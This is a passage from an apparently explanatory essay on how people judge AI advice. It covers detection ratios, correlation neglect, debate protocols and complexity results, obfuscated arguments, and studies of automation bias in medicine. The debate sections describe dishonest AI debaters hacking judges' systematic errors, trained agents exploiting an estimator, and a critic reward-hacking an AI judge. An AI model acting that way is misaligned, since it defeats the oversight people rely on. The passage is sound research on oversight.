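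All of this applies to yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more options, a judge can see that something is wrong and still not find the right answer. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where an AI had little confidence, people who rejected its wrong suggestions went on to answer correctly only 28.9% of the time. If *r* is the chance of finding the right answer after a justified rejection, the ratio the judge needs becomes

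$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{a}{(1-a)\,r}$$

With *r* at 0.289, the judge from the table would lower the 75% assistant's accuracy to 70.4% instead of raising it to 77.5%. This matters less when the judge only has to stop bad work from getting through, because rejecting it is enough.

### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Counting right answers treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as rejecting a right one. The errors a judge catches then count *k* times as much, so the judge is better than accepting everything if

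$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

When *k* is 10, the ratio needed for the 95% assistant falls from 19 to 1.9, so the judge with a ratio of 4 is worth having despite making the results less accurate. In 1,000 answers, this judge prevents 20 errors, which matter as much as 200 false alarms, and raises 95 false alarms.

Values like this are plausible in training, where a false alarm only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues noted. Elsewhere, a false alarm may only lead an expert to take a second look.

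If missed errors do enough harm, though, rejecting everything, or not using the assistant at all, is better than relying on a judge who misses 60% of them. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm per 1,000 answers from the 95% assistant, measured in false alarms, is 50*k* for accepting everything, 950 for rejecting everything, and 30*k* + 95 for using the judge. The judge is therefore the best of the three only when *k* is between 4.75 and 28.5.

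The weights need to come from whoever bears the consequences, but the judge may be using different ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, notes that the downsides people see in errors and in intervening affect how they interpret warning signs. A reviewer who is blamed for delays but never for errors that surface years later will probably reject too little.

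Changing the weight given to each kind of mistake doesn't make advice helpful if the advice affects neither kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a measure of risk with adjustable weights for the two kinds of mistake to compare a real judge's bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendations. The recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the overall rate of mistakes, or to the rate of either kind separately.

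### Counting the same evidence twice

Even people who know exactly how accurate an assistant is can easily mistake its agreement for independent confirmation when both relied on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues give an example of how much can depend on whether a judge and an adviser use the same evidence. One patient in 1,000 has a certain disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%. If both raise a flag and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag is based on the same evidence as the doctor's, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who ignores the overlap will put the chance at 83.1% in both cases.

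To study the cases in between, Amin and colleagues model a person estimating some quantity. The person and the AI have each seen some of the many small clues to it. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, the reciprocal of the variance, measures how much is known. It is τ₀ for what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The person knows these precisions and makes only one mistake, treating the AI's clues as entirely new.

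Write *B* for τ₀ + τ_H. The person's expected squared error without the AI is 1/*B*, and with the AI it is

$$\frac{1}{B+\tau_A} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{(B+\tau_A)^2}$$

The first term is the error there would be if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Asking when the sum is smaller than 1/*B* gives, after some algebra,

$$\tau_A > (2\lambda - 1)(\tau_0 + \tau_H)$$

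If the overlap is below one half, the right side is negative, so any AI helps, however weak. If the overlap is above one half, an AI helps only if its capability exceeds a threshold, and does harm below it.

With τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1 and an overlap of 70%, the person's unaided error is 0.5, and advice helps only if the AI's precision is above 0.8. An AI with precision 0.4 raises the error to 0.514, while one with precision 0.9 lowers it to 0.495. Above about 1.06, the AI alone does better than the person with its help. Amin and colleagues prove that such an upper threshold exists for any overlap if the person keeps neglecting the overlap. Here too, then, a judge who doesn't improve eventually falls below the minimum competence needed to add value.

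The lower threshold rises with the person's own precision. If τ_H doubles to 2 and the overlap stays at 70%, the threshold goes from 0.8 to 1.2, and the AI with precision 0.9 that helped the weaker person now harms the stronger one. Somebody who learns more about a subject will often also come to share more of the AI's clues, which raises the threshold further. Skill at the task therefore doesn't protect people from this kind of harm, but knowing how much of the AI's evidence they already have does.

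*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treat an AI's predictions as independent of their own information and give them too little weight. On average, the AI didn't improve their performance.

Those two mistakes partly offset each other. In a later paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and added a trust parameter, β, which multiplies the weight a person gives to the AI. Advice can hurt a person who neglects overlap completely only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is again one half with full trust (β = 1), but it rises to three quarters with half trust, because a distrustful person counts the shared evidence twice but gives the second count less weight. Such a person also gains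 less from a strong AI, so the AI alone overtakes them sooner.

Kong and colleagues then estimated the parameters from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an answer from one of two 2024 language models. Complete neglect of overlap didn't fit the data. The estimated overlap was also small, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, which is far too low for double counting to do harm. Distrust was the larger problem, as people gave the models little more than a quarter of the weight an ideal Bayesian would. People scored 85.1% with GPT-4o's help, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%.

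To test the effect of better-judged trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the person and the model disagreed. The rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy to 87.7%, slightly below what copying the model would achieve. With Llama, it scored 1.4 points lower than the real participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants' ability to read what the model had written and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. With the weaker model, that ability apparently helped more than better-judged trust.

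## How little can a judge understand and still check a stronger party?

Participants in Kong and colleagues' study apparently gained something by reading a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, has results on how much of such reasoning a judge needs to follow. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying.

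### Questioning a prover who may be lying

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look the same to them, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they changed places. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer has an even chance each time and a less than one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds. The verifier gets strong evidence of a difference they still can't see, and only has to keep the coin toss secret and remember which ball was where.

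An interactive proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of true claims, and must give any prover only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier works in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such a verifier can check answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is usually written IP = PSPACE. One problem in the class is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules limit the length of the game.

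Shamir's method translates the question into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so if the prover supplies a wrong polynomial, it will almost certainly have the wrong value at a point the verifier picks at random. The translation only works for a question that can be written fully as a formula, and nobody has a formula for whether a contract is fair or a research design is sound.

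### Giving the prover an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) avoids the need for a formula by adding a second AI system that tries to expose the first. The judge, H, can be any polynomial-time procedure that turns a question and some statements into a yes or a no. The first system, Alice, makes statements to get a yes, and the second, Bob, makes statements to get a no. In the table, ∃x means "Alice can find a statement x" and ∀y means "whatever reply y Bob gives".

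| Statements before the verdict | Alice wins if | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P, which the judge can solve alone |
| One, from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP, where the judge can check a written proof |
| One from Alice, one from Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

An answer followed by a single critique belongs in the third row. According to the theorem, which covers the last row, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfectly played debates always give the right answer. The proof takes a few lines because a standard definition of PSPACE already describes a game of this kind.

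Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count in two, and gives four for the numbers below 8 and three for 8 to 15. Four is correct, so Bob disputes the three. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 5. Doubling the range adds only one split, so 30 splits are enough for the numbers up to a billion. At each split the judge only has to check that the two parts add up.

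Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since no real system plays perfectly. They tested the idea in practice on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters then saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The judge saw only those pixels and sided with whichever of the two digits it found more likely.

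The honest debater won on 88.9% of pictures when the judge saw six pixels and 85.2% when it saw four, even though the liar could pick the most convincing of the nine possible lies. These figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. So a large part of a weak judge's protection comes from making debaters commit to a claim.

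Random pixels are a weak baseline, however. *AI safety via debate* does not include a comparison with a single helper, but a later version of the experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, does. In the later version, the judge saw four of a picture's 36 cells. On the handwritten digits, it was right 60.6% of the time with random cells and 99.2% of the time when a helper picked the cells that best supported the label given by a classifier with access to the whole picture. Four cells were therefore enough for the judge to identify nearly every digit, provided the helper chose them well and honestly.

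A single consultant chose cells to support whichever digit it could most easily persuade the judge to accept. As it got better at searching for persuasive cells, it picked the right digit less often, with declines of 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of pictures. Accuracy didn't decline under debate, but it was never more than 2.9% better than combining the judge's opinions over many random selections of cells. The opponent seems mainly to have protected the judge from manipulation. With judges that had learned from the evidence the players actually chose, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

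### How much the judge has to read

*Verifying and Decoding in Constant Depth* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2007) shows that a verifier can manage with much less computation than polynomial time allows. The verifier hands most of its own work to the untrusted prover and checks what comes back, which adds only a fixed number of rounds to the proof. The work left for the verifier in each round has the same small depth however long the question is. Depth is the number of steps a calculation takes when all the operations that can run at the same time do so. Because of this small depth, the final verdict depends on only a few bits, so a single run catches a false proof only with some fixed probability, and the check has to be repeated for greater confidence.

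*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge needs to read from the transcript and the question. Its main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a single mistake.

In the prime-counting example, Alice writes a running count of primes beside every number. Her count is 6 beside 14 and 7 beside 15. Bob points to the line for 15. The judge reads that line and the one above, sees that the count went up, and checks whether 15 is prime. It isn't, so Alice loses. If Alice's final count is wrong, there must be a first line where her count is wrong. The line above it is right, so the wrong line doesn't follow from it. Bob has to find that line, but the judge never needs to know how many primes there are. If Bob instead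 points to a line that the judge sees does follow from the one above, Alice wins.

Alice can also write out the test for whether each number is prime, down to elementary steps that combine two bits into one. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to learn which step Bob chose, one bit for the result of that step and two for what went into it:

$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

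For 1,048,576 steps, that comes to 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. The same method works when judging the debate itself takes a long procedure. Alice can write out the procedure, and Bob can point to a wrong step in it. Therefore, if a debate can settle a problem with a polynomial-time judge, it can also settle it with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

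Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a tiny but absolute lower limit on how many bits a judge must read. A judge who reads one bit at a time, choosing each based on the bits already read, has one possible first bit, two possible second bits, four possible third bits, and so on. With 20 reads, at most 1,048,575 different bits could affect the verdict. If the right answer depends on every one of 1,048,576 bits, the judge needs at least 21 reads, no matter how good the debaters are.

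These bits measure how much the judge reads, which isn't quite how much the judge understands. In the proof, the judge already knows the layout of the whole calculation, and so which rule each step should follow. Someone who can read Alice's entry for 15 but doesn't know what a prime is couldn't judge the debate about primes unless Alice broke the test down further.

### Getting the last step right

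All these results assume that the judge answers the small final question correctly, that the debaters play well, and that the argument for a false claim contains a faulty step somebody can find.

Irving and colleagues take their theorem to mean that there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above it. To show how little knowledge it might take, they imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute until they agree on three statements: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can tell that she is wrong, because the conclusion follows from what she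 has accepted. Alice can't switch to disputing another line of the proof, because she began by saying where its first mistake was.

Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical, and people may be bad at checking sentences full of words they don't know. An AI judge can reach the wrong verdict even when the debater arguing for the right answer has made no mistakes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) analyzes 12 wrong verdicts on a test of step-by-step logic. Eleven came from the judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly.

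### Flaws that nobody can find

In the proofs, Bob always finds Alice's mistake because he has unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people debated physics problems under rules designed to stop evasion and ambiguity. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that certainly contained a mistake, but neither side could find it. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

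They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore none at all. One of those statements must be false. But a debater who could reliably identify the false one could find the factors by repeating the question with other values of X, and finding them is extremely hard. So the honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

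A judge might learn to distrust this trick, since the two arguments look so different. But in the physics debates, the honest arguments were also long and complicated, and an error at any of many points would have ruined them. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because if one step in a thousand is wrong, checking 50 of them finds it only 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with debaters of limited power, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could have checked in full, or that would survive a few mistakes.

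The weakness here is mostly in the debaters, so a slightly better judge wouldn't solve the problem. More competence might still help in one way. An experienced physicist may feel, from having worked through many problems, that an approach is suspiciously messy, but be unable to explain why in a way a layperson can check. A judge with similar experience might recognise what the physicist means.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's two statements a probability of 50%. To beat him, Alice would have to say which statement deserves a higher probability, but she doesn't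 know where the factors are either.

This only works for stable arguments, where small changes in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has a thousand independent steps that must all hold. The conclusion is 99% likely if each step is 99.999% likely to be true, but only 37% likely if each is 99.9% likely. No debater can estimate probabilities that finely, so the method can't use such an argument even when it is sound.

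*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) makes the restriction explicit. In its protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on single pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice claims that most of the papers in a field support some assumption, and says that two thirds of them do. If most do not, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she cites. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie by checking one of those at random. If she says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, Bob can object and win, because a single false one would overturn the majority and he would have to check all 50.

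Li and colleagues measure this dependence with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the example of two thirds. If each paper Bob picks leads to another debate, and this continues for *d* levels, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three levels and 99 parts at each, there are 970,299 possible endings, but each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing Alice. About 190 runs are enough to catch her 95% of the time.

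This protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. Honesty is the best strategy on every question rather than only on average, and Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to Alice's. That should make honest play easier for AI systems to learn. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), agents trained on prover-estimator games instead ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or making uninformative moves.

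### Errors a debater can look for

Li and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box that both debaters can consult, and their guarantees rest on the assumption that its answers are correct. Each of the 190 runs ends with a person judging one small claim, and Alice loses if she fails any run. If people wrongly reject 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice will lose 85% of the time, so 99% reliability on easy questions is far from enough.

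Random errors are fairly easy to fix. If three people judge each claim by majority vote and their errors are independent, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and honest Alice loses less than 6% of the time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly argues that random errors should average out during training, and that systematic error is the real danger, such as a bias that makes people misjudge the same kind of claim in the same direction. The paper leaves open how low systematic error has to be.

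Three judges with the same blind spot will all vote the same way. Worse, the debaters choose which question the judge answers. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial that debate works on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, which tests of average accuracy don't measure. If a debate could end on any of a million small questions and the judge is wrong about one in a thousand, the judge would get a thousand questions wrong, and a dishonest debater may need to reach only one of them.

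Training rewards AI debaters for finding these mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that limiting the length of critiques kept a critic from exploiting an AI judge, but warns that debate training without such restrictions would probably lead to exploitation. The limits can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), biases swayed them whatever kind of reasoning they gave for their verdicts, although those who relied on physical evidence were right more often.

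*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up under any such set of errors.

It is hard to decide what ε is a share of. People may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer every debate towards strange questions that fall mostly within that small share. One commenter raised the opposite worry, that Bob could use his allowance to overrule every answer relevant to a particular dispute, since those would be a tiny share of all questions. An honest Alice could not then win. No one can measure ε directly on questions without an answer key,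 either. One suggestion in the discussion is to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which would set the margin by what keeps the system useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

The theory therefore implies that a judge needs to know very little but must apply it very reliably. The judge doesn't have to be able to produce the answer, follow the whole argument or define most of its terms, but must know the rule that a single step should obey and apply it correctly to whichever step the debaters choose. A generalist who is right about 99% of ordinary questions may fall below this minimum. Someone who can only do sums, but never gets one wrong, would meet it in any debate that can be settled by checking a sum. Programs that check formal proofs come close to this standard,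 but only for claims that someone can state in their formal language.

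## Do people with little expertise gain or lose from AI advice?

In experiments, people with little expertise tend to gain more from AI advice than experts do, as long as most of it is right. They follow more of the advice, so they also tend to lose more when it is wrong. They tend to gain even though they usually have to judge a whole diagnosis or answer, with nobody to break it into steps for them. In complexity theorists' models of debate, by contrast, the judge only has to get one small step right.

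Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary information. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Most experiments that compare novices with experts come from medicine. The earlier ones, from about 2020 to 2024, used either image classifiers that did one narrow task or advice the experimenters had made up.

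### Right and wrong advice on medical images

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or training to be, to diagnose pictures of pigmented skin lesions. They chose among seven diagnoses, first alone and then after seeing the probability an AI gave to each one. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The least experienced changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the most experienced changed 14.7%. Less experienced people tended to gain more from the AI's advice, although the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18).

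Tschandl and colleagues also gave 155 participants sabotaged advice. Where the AI's top diagnosis was correct, the researchers altered its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and the sabotage misled people at every level of experience.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The last two columns below show the overall accuracy that the measured rates imply for an AI that is correct 70% of the time, as on those 40 mammograms, and for one that is correct 95% of the time.

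| Radiologists | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall, with a 70% AI | Overall, with a 95% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

The three groups perform almost equally well when the advice is right. When it is wrong, the most experienced group is right more than twice as often as the least experienced. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, only the most experienced group is more accurate than the AI, and only slightly. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the least experienced group nearly catches up, because there are few errors for anyone to miss. A hospital that looked only at average scores could conclude that experience no longer mattered.

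As Diagnostic Imaging notes, Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the mistakes that followed wrong advice might have happened anyway.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. The three groups did about equally well on these scans without the AI, so their unaided ratings did not indicate which group would be misled. Each figure comes from only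 30 readings.

False reassurance from an AI can do as much damage as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists' eyes also settled on those images less often and for less time, which suggests that they were checking less.

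### Doubting advice and following it anyway

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated advice with that label lower, but the label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy.

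Each doctor saw two cases with wrong advice. Among non-radiologists, 42% got both cases wrong and 17% got both right. Among radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. So with wrong advice, non-radiologists were right about 38% of the time and radiologists about 50%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to tell whether a doctor was susceptible or unlucky. If every non-radiologist had had the same 38% chance of being right on each case, 39% of them would still have got both wrong.

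The radiologists were much better at noticing wrong advice. They rated it well below right advice, while the other doctors rated it only a little lower. But when the advice was wrong, the radiologists still gave the wrong diagnosis about half the time. Both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so some of these doctors may have doubted the advice without acting on their doubts.

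In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates from a language model and separately decided which BI-RADS category an image belonged to and what to do for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still followed the model's error when deciding what to do. They knew enough to classify those images correctly, so ignorance alone can't explain why they followed the model.

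### Do the weakest gain the most?

More recent medical studies mostly confirm that AI raises novices' average scores more than experts'. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a study in which 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without an AI called PanDerm. Clinicians with low competence gained 17%, those with medium competence 12% and those with high competence 6%. Overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, but PanDerm alone scored 81%, so on average the clinicians did about as well as they would have by copying it. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* also found that less experienced readers generally gained the most.

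Part of the novices' gain may come from flagging more cases. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that with AI, generalist doctors' sensitivity rose from 64.6% to 92.5%, while dermatologists' rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%. But the generalists' specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared, fell by 6.3%, while the dermatologists' did not fall. This is probably a good trade in cancer screening, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Still, the gain in sensitivity overstates how much better the generalists became at telling cancerous lesions from harmless ones.

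Experts also have less room to improve. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were already right on most cases, which limited how much advice could help them. A small gain for experts in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well they use advice.

Another possible distortion is regression to the mean. Suppose two doctors each diagnose 70% of cases correctly in the long run. In a test of ten cases without AI, one gets five right through bad luck and the other gets nine right through good luck. If they take another test with an AI that has no effect on their accuracy, each can expect to get about seven right. It will look as if the AI helped a weak doctor and hurt a strong one.

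Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how large this illusion can be. In their data, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions in chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, the AI seemed to remove about 3.6 points of error for every ten points a radiologist had without it. They found no reliable relationship between skill and benefit when they measured each on different cases. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited either. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

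This calls for caution about any claim that "the weakest gain most" if the weakest are simply those who scored lowest on the same test. It doesn't overturn the results on skin lesions, because Tschandl and colleagues grouped people by years of experience, which luck on a test can't change. Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied only radiologists, so their study had no real novices. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung-nodule detection, reports that sensitivity rose by 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior readers. That comparison also calls for caution, because the figure for senior readers comes from a single study and studies define "junior" differently.

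Whether the AI helped the radiologists depended on how wrong its estimate was. On average, their own error shrank by 0.7 points when the AI was within 20 points of the truth, on a scale of 0 to 100, and grew by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Estimates that bad were rare, but one of them added about as much error as 25 good ones removed.

Advice from language models shows a similar pattern. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 doctors five cases of rare blood diseases each. Seven doctors came from each of four levels of experience, ranging from those who had just finished residency to consultant haematologists. For each case, the doctors made one diagnosis alone, another after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third after reading its reasoning. The less experienced doctors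 improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's suggestions didn't include the right diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve or did worse. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant effect of seniority among 42 orthopaedic doctors, but it left out junior doctors and may have been too small to detect a difference.

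### Experts who turn down good advice

Experts' knowledge makes them harder to mislead, but it can also make them harder to help. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites what it finds. Twenty of the doctors had at least ten years' experience after residency. The 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of them got worse.

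CORA's help made the doctors more accurate, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. The published counts imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 occasions, or 87.5%, while the doctors with its help were right on 608. On 171 occasions the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctors switched to CORA's answer on 110 of these and missed the other 61. On another 48, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctors kept their answer on 31. They also gave up six correct answers that CORA agreed with. Compared with copying, the doctors therefore avoided 31 of CORA's mistakes but lost 67 of its right answers.

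The doctors' resistance to CORA's advice still prevented 31 wrong answers. A doctor who copied CORA every time would have made all 48 of its mistakes. Whether preventing those 31 is worth losing 67 right answers depends on how much harm the mistakes would do, and on whether CORA stays as accurate as it was on these questions.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The two groups turned out not to differ in skill. Everyone first took a short lesson explaining that good praise is specific and credits the student's effort. An AI then gave verdicts, exactly 80% of which were right by design. The table compares the results without AI and with the AI's verdict alone.

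| | Tutors, without AI | Tutors, with AI | Others, without AI | Others, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Mistakes where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

The non-tutors followed the AI more than the tutors did, so they made fewer mistakes when it was right and more when it was wrong. Because the AI was right four times out of five, following it more helped them overall. The difference between the two groups' gains could be due to chance, but the differences in how often they made each kind of mistake with AI are statistically significant.

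The tutors' training seems to have made them more suspicious of all the AI's verdicts without making them better at telling which ones were wrong. They rejected 34% of the wrong verdicts and 20.6% of the right ones, while the others rejected 24.5% and 13.4%. Both groups were therefore less than twice as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one, and the tutors' ratio was slightly lower. Neither group came near the fourfold ratio needed to improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time.

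The non-tutors' advantage depended on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time and people had reacted to its right and wrong verdicts as they did here, both groups would have scored about three points lower with it than without it. The non-tutors would then have fallen below the minimum competence needed to avoid being harmed by the advice, even though their own abilities were the same.

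In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with an AI outperformed, on average, both the people alone and the AI alone only where the people were already better than the AI. Expertise seems to help people add value, but only if they know something the AI doesn't. A tutor who is right 70% of the time may often disagree with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but the tutor will usually be the one who is wrong.

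### Why trivia players did better

Skilled quiz players came much closer to using advice well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. On collaborative questions, the team gave its own answer, saw both agents' answers with their confidence and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

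The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Picking an agent at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time, and picking a correct agent whenever there was one would have raised that to 77.6%. The teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and were somewhat more likely to miss a right answer from an agent. In 5.5% of cases, they found the right answer when neither they nor the agents had it at first.

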